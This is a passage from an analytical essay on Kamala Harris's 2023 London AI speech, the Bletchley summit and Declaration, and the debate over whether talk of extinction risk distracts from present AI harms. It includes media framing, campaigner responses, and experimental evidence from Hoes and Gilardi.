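The summit did not ignore present harms, which makes Harris's criticism less fair. Four of the eight roundtables on its first day dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The other four were about what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the roundtable on society, which covered subjects including crime, online safety, disruption of elections and global inequality. According to summaries the UK government published that day, the participants concluded that AI posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In London the same day, Harris asked whether disinformation was not existential for democracy. There is no sign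 that either copied the other. By November 2023, this wider use of "existential" was evidently common enough for people at Sunak's summit to adopt it.

The participants in the session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, were more cautious. They agreed that current models did not present an existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. But they thought there was too little evidence to rule it out, and said that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development. A reader of the summaries alone might therefore conclude that the summit was more certain about the existential threat to democracy than the one to humanity. The government published the summaries as the summit's chair and not as British policy, so they do not prove that Sunak shared either view.

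The summit's focus may have moved towards present harms before it began. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told TIME that the event had at first seemed almost entirely about distant harms. She thought its scope had changed late, and welcomed the change. Harris's speech cannot have caused it, because the members of Congress who wrote to her on 31 October already knew about the roundtable on society. Earlier American pressure may have helped, since her office had worked to get civil society leaders invited.

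The European Union and 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the British government announced as the event opened. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has one paragraph on AI's risks in daily life and a longer one on frontier AI.

| | Risks in daily life | Risks from frontier AI |
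|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content | Misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and disinformation |
| Importance | "Critically important" | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Urgency | The countries affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them | Understanding and addressing them is "especially urgent" |
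| Plans | Support for work in existing international bodies | A shared agenda, a research network and further summits |
| Length of paragraph | About 105 words | About 180 words |

The declaration mentions housing, employment, health and justice as fields already using AI, which covers much of what Harris talked about. It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Harris and the signatories agree closely on the importance of both kinds of risk.

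Harris's speech and the Bletchley Declaration use the word "safety" differently. The declaration says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, and its plan of action is about frontier AI. Its paragraph on daily life mentions safety only once, in a long list between regulation and human oversight. Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover the full range of AI's risks. The United States joined a declaration that mainly used the narrower meaning on the same day that its vice president asked the world to widen it. The inconsistency is small by diplomatic standards, since 28 countries rarely agree on a text that suits all of them.

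When the summit closed, Sunak said the participants had looked at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to misuse and loss of control. But the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gave the event's purpose as finding the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the meeting had put long-term risks at the forefront of the debate on AI safety.

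### How the headlines divided

Harris had named catastrophic threats and then said that others mattered too, so editors could base a headline on either point. Some journalists reported a warning about the end of humanity, as in *Kamala Harris Proposes AI Security Initiative And Warns Of Existential Threats*, from Indonesia's VOI. *Nations Sign the Bletchley Declaration in Support of Ethical AI* (2023), from the entertainment industry news service ETCentric, opened with Harris's warning to leaders that the existential threats of AI were "very real". It presented her remarks as summing up the prevailing view of the governments at the summit, almost the reverse of Politico's "gentle rebuke".

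Others described the speech as a turn away from extinction risks. The day before it, Stickings (2023) wrote in the Emirati newspaper The National that Harris would call for attention to everyday harms such as bias and disinformation "as well as" doomsday scenarios. The headline, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, reflected only the first part of that appeal. The New York Times headline about existential harm, which Harris's office circulated, went furthest in presenting the speech as a turn away from extinction.

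On the morning of the speech, The Independent ran a story by Hughes, based on the advance excerpts, under a headline about limiting the risk of an "existential" AI threat. Later that day, after the speech, the site's headline was about tackling the "full spectrum" of AI risks. The later story included several examples that Harris's office had left out of the excerpts, which probably made it easier to see what was new.

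The Associated Press story also appeared under contrasting headlines. The American broadcaster PBS ran it as *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence* (Chan and Lawless, 2023), which emphasized the summit. A Canadian newspaper used the headline that Harris's office had circulated, *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI* (Chan and Lawless), which also mentioned her call for action. In both versions, the reporters wrote that she had urged Britain and other countries to go "further and faster", a paraphrase that makes the speech sound more critical of Britain than her own words do.

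Headlines like these are poor evidence of what Harris meant, but they show that her message was easy to misread. A reader who saw only the word "existential" could not tell which kind of threat she was talking about.

### Opposing an exclusive focus on catastrophe

The evidence is very good that Harris meant to argue against focusing only on catastrophe. Her staff wrote this in their background briefing before she spoke, and other officials told Politico the same afterwards. The next day Harris herself said that the United States had wanted "to require" attention to the full spectrum. These sources all come from her side, but that hardly matters here, because politicians' aides have little reason to invent a disagreement with an ally, and this one fits what she had been saying since May.

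It is less clear that she was criticising Sunak in particular. Before she arrived, ITPro Today described "diverging priorities" between Downing Street and the White House, and his agenda was the most prominent example of the emphasis she disliked. But Sunak had not called for an exclusive focus on catastrophe, and his summit did not have one. She seems to have been arguing about how much weight to give catastrophic risks, before an audience that would know Sunak was hosting the summit. "Gentle rebuke" is a fair description of how the speech sounded, but the evidence falls slightly short of showing that she intended one.

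### Undercutting the summit

The evidence that Harris wanted to undercut the summit is much weaker. It consists of the date, the separate venue, the reported invitations to researchers and her brief mention of Bletchley, all of which have ordinary explanations. The summit was the reason for her trip, so any speech in London would have fallen close to it, and a vice president with announcements to make will usually want her own event.

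American conduct at Bletchley also counts against it. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke there on the same day that Harris spoke in London. Her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), is about "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI", from misuse and from systems that do not behave as people intend. It does not mention bias, discrimination or deepfakes. Raimondo welcomed Britain's new institute, announced the American one at Sunak's summit and promised a formal partnership between them. The two governments signed that agreement the following year, and in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* she called it the culmination of her promise at Bletchley.

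The US government was more likely dividing the work between Raimondo, who dealt with frontier AI inside the summit, and Harris, who spoke about the wider range of harms outside it, than trying to make the summit fail. If it had wanted failure, it probably would not have sent a cabinet member to speak in the summit's terms, signed the declaration and given the host something to announce. According to Bloomberg, Sunak had also sought Biden's backing for the event in June.

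Harris could still have taken attention from Sunak without meaning to hurt him. Associated Press reporters wrote in a preview carried by the Sentinel Colorado that she "may divert attention" from the summit. Her staff must have seen this too, and they went ahead. The reported invitations are the hardest part to explain innocently, because an organiser who cared about the summit could have met researchers on another day. Even so, the invitations look more like carelessness about Sunak's feelings than a plan to draw people away from his summit.

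### Claiming leadership

Washington's wish to claim leadership is the easiest of the three to establish, because officials stated it repeatedly. In the background briefing, they described Harris as re-asserting American leadership, and the White House fact sheet presented her announcements as a demonstration of it. At Bletchley, Harris said that Biden had intended his executive order as a model for other nations. She added that, "potentially immodestly", American action was "inspiring and instructive" to them.

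The United States also had a stronger basis for leading on AI. Bloomberg cited Stanford University figures showing that Britain's AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment, less than a tenth of the American total. Most of the leading AI companies were American. Biden's order was binding on them, while Sunak could bring people together but relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

Raimondo told the summit that "we will compete as nations", according to Bloomberg. In her prepared text, she mentions competition in half a sentence, then appeals for global solutions. Harris struck a similar balance at Downing Street on the evening of her speech. She thanked Sunak for hosting the summit and spoke of the leadership the two countries were providing together (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting*).

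Her staff probably connected leadership with the wider definition of AI safety. If AI safety meant only testing frontier models, Britain had a head start, because its Frontier AI Taskforce was already negotiating access to models with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If it also meant civil rights, consumer protection and the government's own use of algorithms, Biden's order made the United States appear to be ahead. The wider definition suited Harris's government, but she also believed in it and had shown concern for the victims of present harms long before the summit.

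## How campaigners on present harms responded

Campaigners on present harms had complained for much of 2023 that warnings about extinction were getting too much attention, and several of their organisations thanked Harris for the speech. The main criticism from their side came from a researcher who shared her concern about the harms but thought she was wrong to call them "existential".

### Praise from Congress and campaign groups

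Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Ed Markey welcomed the speech the day Harris gave it. The day before, they had led the congressional letter asking her for an inclusive definition of AI safety. In a joint statement from Jacobs's office, they said Harris had made clear the need to prevent "the full range of harms from AI", including harms to society. They called her commitment a significant step in the right direction and asked Congress for comprehensive laws on privacy, fairness and transparency. They did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, or use the word "existential".

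Nine days after the speech, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) led a longer letter of thanks. Eighteen other organisations signed it, although the group gave the number as 19 in its headline. Among them were two national teachers' unions, the consumer group Public Citizen, the digital rights groups Access Now and Fight for the Future, and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI.

The signatories commended Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms". They repeated three of her four examples and said people needed to hear such stories so that policymakers could prevent more such harms. They added two real cases to her question about democracy: deepfakes in Slovakia and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition. They wrote that the Slovak deepfakes "were used to sway the electorate", but gave no evidence that any votes had changed.

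In its introduction to the letter, Tech Oversight praised Harris for taking on present harms "over industry-led talking points" that obscured people's experiences. This was not quite accurate, since she had also asked governments to deal with catastrophic threats. The signatories, like some headline writers, left out that half of her argument. Their letter is good evidence that she pleased organisations that already agreed with her, but not that she changed anyone's mind.

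Encode Justice was already campaigning on both present harms and possible catastrophes. On 25 October, a week before the speech, it published *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the March letter calling for a pause in AI training. The two groups asked Congress for three policies to address current and future harms. They argued that AI governance "is not zero-sum" and that lawmakers should reject a "false choice" between the two.

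Encode later worked on catastrophic risk with one of the groups most associated with the issue. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most powerful AI models. Another co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is connected to the centre that published the extinction statement, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Encode also sponsored a follow-up bill in 2025, which civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists Tech Oversight California among the supporters. Its name suggests a link to the group that led the thank-you letter.

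### The communique from Bletchley Park

While Harris was in London, some of the civil society guests at the summit were making a similar case. Seven organisations and five individual experts signed CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They issued it on the summit's first day, despite the title. The Ada Lovelace Institute, another signatory, published the same text on its website as *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), with an introduction that describes the signatories as reflecting on their time at the summit "so far".

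The signatories wanted governments to regulate "the full range of risks", starting by enforcing existing laws. They said a decade's worth of evidence already existed on discrimination, breaches of privacy and other harms. They asked for independent testing of AI systems at every stage, legal liability, redress for victims, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They rejected voluntary measures for dealing with these harms, whereas Harris had presented the companies' voluntary commitments as a first step towards legislation.

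They also explained how work on the two kinds of risk could fit together, which Harris had not done. They argued that a society without the laws and institutions to deal with current problems will be unprepared for future ones. For instance, a regulator that can demand documents from an insurer and fine it for a faulty algorithm would have some of the powers needed to deal with a dangerous frontier model. The argument has limits, because an inspector who can find a mistake in a state's rules for medical cover may not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

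The communique does not mention Harris, and the people who wrote it were attending the summit when she spoke. It is evidence that they agreed with her, but not that she influenced them. If there was any influence, it is more likely that they influenced her. One signatory, Alondra Nelson, had made the case for a wider definition in Science that July. The head of another, the Center for Democracy and Technology, had attended Harris's July meeting. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the summit's roundtable on society, also signed. So did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, which suggests that the case appealed to some people on the other side of the dispute.

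None of the communique's 12 signatories signed Tech Oversight's letter, so the two documents represent 31 different organisations and individuals. Harris praised Sunak the next day for inviting civil society, but the communique's signatories complained that the government had invited only a small part of it. They said their own views could not replace those of the many communities affected by AI, particularly outside the richer countries.

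### Chen's case against the word "safety"

Two weeks after the speech, the policy director of Data & Society, an American research institute, published a warning to people who had applauded it. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, did not dispute the harms Harris had named. He objected to her making "AI safety" the heading under which governments would deal with them. His argument runs as follows:

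1. "AI safety" is the name of a community as well as an idea. Chen took this suggestion from a forthcoming paper by Ahmed and colleagues. He described the community as well funded, well connected and worried about extinction, and thought it increasingly set the terms of public debate.
2. Politicians need to hold different interest groups together, and the phrase "safe AI" offers something to both camps. Chen thought Harris had used it in this way, and called the move smart politics.
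3. Once everyone is arguing about safety, governments tend to offer the remedies that suit the word, such as technical standards, reporting requirements and audits.
4. Those remedies leave alone the constant surveillance and the decline in workers' power that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable.

Chen supported the third step with an example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that the phrase made state violence look legitimate as long as officials followed the rules. Reformers then concentrated on modernising the police, and the policies helped lead to a much larger prison system. Chen feared that AI campaigners could similarly end up able to demand better audits but not to question why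 companies were collecting so much data and taking so much from workers.

The Home Office's replacement of a biased facial recognition algorithm illustrates Chen's worry. An auditor could reasonably call the change a success, yet it does not settle whether the police should be searching millions of faces at all. Harris's announcements also fit his description fairly well, since most of the new domestic policy consisted of testing, guidance and impact assessments.

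But administrative remedies can matter a great deal to the people concerned, as the TennCare case showed. Prompt hearings are the kind of modest procedural repair that Chen thought might distract from larger reforms. The word "safety" doesn't always lead to weak rules either. The communique cited medicine, cars and aircraft as industries that governments regulate to make products safe. It accepted the term "AI safety" and still questioned whether AI was the right tool for a given task.

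Chen's historical example is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that talk of safety usually narrows reform. He also described people who fear extinction as warning about "self-aware machines", which is a poor summary of their case because a system could escape human control without being aware of anything.

### Wang's case for arguing over the word

Wang took a more favourable view of Harris's argument in a September 2024 essay, describing AI safety as a "boundary object", something that different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047, which Encode co-sponsored, was mainly about preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Biden's executive order nonetheless put civil rights,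 lost jobs and biological weapons under the same heading, which allowed people with very different concerns to support it.

Wang interpreted Harris's question about the woman threatened with deepfakes as a challenge to the summit's framing, asking "safety for whom?" People who fear extinction would usually answer that they mean everybody. Drawing on the scholar Lucy Suchman, Wang objected that "everybody" can hide the particular people whom AI harms when it works as intended, such as welfare claimants treated unfairly by an automated system. Wang wrongly placed Harris's remarks at the summit, which makes Harris's challenge look more direct than it was.

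In the essay, Wang criticized other terms, such as "catastrophic risk" and an AI "cold war" with China, as mainly serving particular commercial and political interests and cutting off debate. For example, an American official who treats Chinese progress in AI as an existential danger may overlook that a race between the two countries could increase the danger.

Chen and Wang both wanted limits on what companies and governments do with AI and stronger protection for workers, but they disagreed over tactics. Wang thought campaigners should contest the meaning of "safety" because it was still unsettled, while Chen thought they should resist the label because the better-funded camp already had the advantage. Wang's approach works only if weaker groups have a real chance of winning that contest, and Chen's would leave officials free to define AI safety without campaigners' input.

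### The claim that extinction distracts

Many campaigners on present harms also believed that talk of extinction diverted attention from their concerns. Harris did not make this claim in London, although her staff objected in a background note to an "overriding focus" on catastrophe. The editors of the journal Nature had made the claim in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to their editorial, quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

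Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the claim into a formal argument. According to its first premise, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame public debate around future risks.
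- It leads politicians to aim legislation at AI systems that do not yet exist.

The second premise is that talk of extinction, if it has these effects, distracts from the harm AI is doing today. Swoboda and colleagues doubted both premises. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the investment and the warnings more simply. More investment could also fund work on present problems. Executives had signed the extinction statement, but so had academics and others who did not share their financial interests.

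Risto Uuk, one of the paper's writers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so he has a stake in the answer. The reasoning is still sound. If nobody has shown that talk of extinction causes these effects, the claim is unproven, though it may be true.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

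Participants in each experiment were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

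Participants then rated existential and immediate risks on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was how likely they thought the harm was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two in May because they realised the capability question might be mixing likelihood and impact.

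If talk of extinction distracts readers from immediate harms, those who saw the existential headlines should have given those harms lower ratings. The table shows the estimated effects. Each p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

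| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
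| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, but only one of those six is statistically significant. In February, reading about extinction apparently also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it.

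The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, which only just missed significance. It did not recur in June, and the June result should be more reliable because the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But half the participants in May were British and none were in June, so a difference between the two countries could also partly explain the different results.

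The paper's title slightly overstates its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi wrote only that they had found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the effect on perceived impact, so a small fall is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they were comparing biased software with the end of humanity. Many may have given both close to the maximum score, or people outside the field may not rank harms by size the way Bostrom did. In the second case, Harris's broad use of "existential" may have sounded less strange to the public than to researchers.

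In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, and Gilardi said public debate should not be "either-or". Their findings support Harris's view that people can take both kinds of danger seriously, and suggest that learning about one does not make readers stop caring about the other, at least immediately after they see a few headlines.

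### Newspapers, officials and money

The experiments could not test what happens when the two subjects compete for space or time. Nobody who read about extinction had to give up an article on wrongful arrests, but an editor with one free page, a minister with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. A single session also could not show the effects of months of coverage. In a review of research, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the findings weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts these findings with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

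Newer experiments have tested which dangers persuade people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Human extinction also came last in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026 by the Social Change Lab, a British research group. Given these results, Harris's decision to talk about individuals looks sensible, although none of her four examples was about jobs or children.

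If extinction worries so few people, it is unlikely to be displacing their other concerns. It could still displace those concerns in government policy. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. A warning from a few famous scientists and chief executives might therefore change a minister's priorities without changing public opinion.

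In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), AlgorithmWatch, a European research and campaign group, took long-term risks seriously but objected to making superintelligence the sole focus of policy. It accepted that work on present and future dangers could in theory be complementary, but argued that this fails in practice when people rank dangers by expected harm and count all future generations, because no violation of a living person's rights can then outweigh extinction.

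Loi and colleagues also suggested that neglecting present harms could itself lead to a catastrophe. Human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then be unable to cooperate against a threat to humanity. This connects Harris's question about democracy more firmly to existential risk in the narrow sense, though Loi and colleagues acknowledged that part of their argument needed more empirical research.

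AlgorithmWatch reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also said that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy had placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that people worried about extinction had money and access. To show that they also drew attention away from present harms, AlgorithmWatch would need evidence that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to those harms. The foundation money that Harris announced in London suggests that donors still supported other work on AI after months of warnings about extinction.

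AlgorithmWatch kept making the case after Hoes and Gilardi published their findings. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argued that companies talk about future dangers to make current ones seem small. He noted that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence lends his argument some support, but she could have had other reasons for weakening the Act, including pressure from industry over costs. The EU has also since banned "nudification" apps, so fear of extinction did not stop it from legislating on present harms.

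Some campaigners have stopped treating present harms and existential risk as rival causes. In late February 2026 PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as focused on AI's existing harms. The march peaked at about 300 people. Some speakers warned of extinction, while marchers also worried about artists' livelihoods and data centres' water use. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, said in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that there were "good points on both sides" and that the two did not have to be "played out against each other".

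## How people worried about extinction, and political opponents, responded

In November 2023, the people best known for warning about extinction said little publicly about Harris's speech. People who shared their worry argued about it mainly in the summer of 2024, when she became the Democratic candidate for president and they had to decide whether to support her. Conservatives criticised the speech within a day, mostly for other reasons.

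### November 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, wrote one of the longest accounts of the summit. *On the UK Summit* (2023) covers Sunak, King Charles, Elon Musk and several chief executives, but does not mention Harris or her speech. Mowshowitz welcomes China's involvement and notes that Biden's executive order had somewhat overshadowed the event.

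Mowshowitz was more disappointed with the summit itself. He complained that the Bletchley Declaration neglected existential risk, and wrote that "catastrophic" was not as good as "existential" or "extinction" but would have to do. He was also dismayed that Sunak, who had previously named the danger plainly, avoided doing so in his closing speech. ControlAI, a campaign group, made a similar complaint. Harris had done rather well by that standard, since she had said the day before Sunak's speech that AI could endanger "the very existence of humanity".

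Mowshowitz would probably have liked her four examples less. When another participant reported a discussion of elections and misinformation at Bletchley, he replied that he still saw no evidence that AI was making such problems worse overall. He also thought that people who call a language model biased are often really complaining that the world is biased. But when the participant praised an early speaker for calling the choice between work on present harms and work on catastrophes a "false debate", Mowshowitz agreed emphatically, describing the supposed trade-off as "itself a distraction from doing good things".

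Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent scientists to warn about extinction, signed a joint statement with Chinese colleagues, which Mowshowitz reproduced. They wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades" and that future systems might escape human control. They also listed nearer dangers, including convincing misinformation and help for terrorists who want weapons of mass destruction. They did not respond to Harris, but their list overlaps with hers on misinformation and biological weapons. It leaves out biased decisions, wrongful arrests and deepfake abuse.

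GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) describes Sunak's interview with Musk as the summit's biggest celebrity attraction. Competition from the interview and the week's other news may partly explain why people who feared extinction gave the speech so little attention. Harris had also conceded their main point before making her own, which campaigners on present harms had been making for months. The limited response from people who feared extinction doesn't show that they agreed with her.

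### Transformer's reading

Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Two days into Harris's campaign, Nover wrote in *What Kamala Harris means for AI* that nobody yet knew how she would govern, so he looked for clues in what she had already said and done. Others did the same, and the London speech came to matter more than when she gave it.

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who edits the newsletter Transformer, was encouraged. He wrote there, in *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, that Harris took AI's potential risks seriously, and cited her remark about the existence of humanity and her examples of cyberattacks and biological weapons. He added that she had "also shown an interest" in broadening AI safety to include present harms, and quoted her definition. He did not quote the four questions or her claim that other threats "feel existential". A reader who knew the speech only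 from his article would think it was mainly about catastrophe, with present harms as an addition.

Hashim's subheading said that Harris had acknowledged existential risks and "called for legislation to tackle those risks". That goes a little beyond the transcript, Harris's *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She did ask Congress to strengthen "AI safety", but she had already defined the term to include threats to individuals. She justified regulating companies by citing their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. The only protections she specified were for "AI and privacy". Her request could cover a law against extinction risk or one that dealt only with faulty algorithms.

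Hashim also considered whether Harris's ties to the technology industry might weaken her position. Sheryl Sandberg, Jony Ive and Marc Benioff had donated to her earlier campaigns, her brother-in-law was Uber's chief legal officer, and a former campaign chief was lobbying for Google. He concluded that none of this seemed to have affected her approach to regulating AI.

### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

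Effective altruists try to use their money and time to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. On 21 August 2024, alexlintz (2024) posted *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* on the movement's online forum, urging readers to consider working on the election or donating money. Many of the volunteers behind the post had left jobs in AI safety to work on the election. They wanted Harris to win and argued, among other things, that AI policy would go better under her than under Donald Trump. At first they cited the London speech as a sign that she was concerned about existential risk.

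One commenter thought this far too generous. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. Harris was in Britain for a summit about existential safety. She could hardly leave the subject out without snubbing an ally, so her mention of it reveals little about what she believed.
2. She gave it only a few sentences, then moved to harms that have nothing to do with the survival of humanity.
3. Nobody who truly feared the death of everyone alive would compare it with one man's trouble with his health insurance.
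4. She talked about present harms repeatedly in the rest of the speech and never came back to catastrophe.

The commenter concluded that Harris was basically rejecting AI safety, citing Politico's description of the speech as a rebuke to Sunak. If this was the best evidence her supporters could find, the commenter added, it was a reason to worry more about her. The commenter said Trump had at least explained, without being asked about existential risk, how a deepfake might start a war.

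The critic and Hashim were using the same text, but they selected different parts of it.

| Passage in the speech | The forum critic | Hashim in Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence | Quoted it, as diplomatic politeness | Quoted it, as evidence of real concern |
| Other threats "also feel existential" | Quoted it | Left it out |
| The four questions | Quoted three, leaving out democracy | Left them out |
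| The definition of AI safety, including "threats to humanity as a whole" | Left it out | Quoted it |
| Developers must give the government their safety test results | Quoted it, in a list of present harms | Left it out |
| Some companies put profit before people's wellbeing | Quoted part of it | Quoted it |
| The call for new legislation | Left it out | Quoted it |
| The US AI Safety Institute | Left it out | Left it out |

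The critic was right that Harris said very little about catastrophic threats, but left out her definition a few sentences later, which returns to them and begins with "threats to humanity as a whole". The critic also counted the rule about test results among her present harms, although the tests were partly meant to find dangerous capabilities. And Harris said only that losing a health plan and the end of humanity both belonged within AI safety, not that they were equally bad.

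The possibility that Harris was only being polite is harder to rule out. Any guest would have mentioned the summit's subject, so her mentioning it is weak evidence of what she feared. Her interview at the DealBook Summit four weeks later is better evidence, because she was not Sunak's guest there. The critic had asked for an example of Harris raising, unprompted, the danger of AI taking over. She did so at DealBook, though she described it as a future danger. She seems to have accepted that catastrophe was possible without thinking it especially urgent, which doesn't fit either the critic's reading or Hashim's very well.

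The post's author agreed with the critic that the quotations were not good evidence of personal concern, and rewrote the passage to say that Harris focused on present harms but had expressed some concern about existential risk. In a later version of the essay, he compared the two candidates on a list of qualities and called it "unclear" which of them better appreciated AI risk. He still preferred Harris, mainly because he thought her more competent, more respectful of democracy and more likely to listen to advisers who were worried about AI.

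Another commenter defended Harris while conceding most of the critic's argument. This person also doubted that she deeply believed in existential risk, but thought it mattered less than it seemed, because politicians constantly balance the wishes of voters, donors and allies. The commenter argued that politicians' public statements still matter because they face consequences for breaking their word, but considered the administration's record much stronger evidence than the speech. That record included the AI Safety Institute, the companies' voluntary commitments and the executive order, which the Republican platform promised to repeal.

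The critic had already accepted that the record was fairly good, so the remaining disagreement was over whether Harris deserved credit for it and would continue it. In another discussion, a sceptic argued that the administration had done useful work on AI largely in spite of her, because colleagues saw her as a liability and gave her little influence. Chakravorti (2024) took the opposite view in *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI*, arguing that if she had ever had broad authority to coordinate the government's work on a subject, it was on AI. Her aides' claim that she pressed colleagues to finish the executive order before her trip supports him, though they had an obvious reason to make her look influential.

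These exchanges show that people worried about extinction read the speech in very different ways, but not how many held each view. The relevant remarks came from a handful of commenters, and the critic in the August discussion mentioned making the argument before, so some of the hostile comments may come from a single person. Forum users are also unusually keen to argue, and those who found the speech unremarkable had little reason to post.

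### The cost of stretching the word

Some critics objected to Harris's vocabulary as well as her priorities. One thought her question about the health plan showed, at best, that she did not know what "existential" meant. Others might reply that she was using the word literally. In a comment on a different subject under Mowshowitz's *AI #41*, a reader pointed out that an existential threat is strictly a threat to the existence of something, which need not be humanity. This defence works fairly well for a threat to democracy, but less well for the man in Harris's example, who might lose his savings or his health but would usually survive.

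The practical worry is that officials and voters will lose a short way to single out dangers from which nobody recovers. Suppose a law required AI companies to publish a plan for reducing existential risk. Under the narrow meaning, a company would have to explain how it would stop its model from helping to cause a pandemic or escaping human control. Under Harris's meaning, it could claim to have complied by publishing a plan for handling insurance appeals more fairly, which might be a good plan but not the kind Congress wanted.

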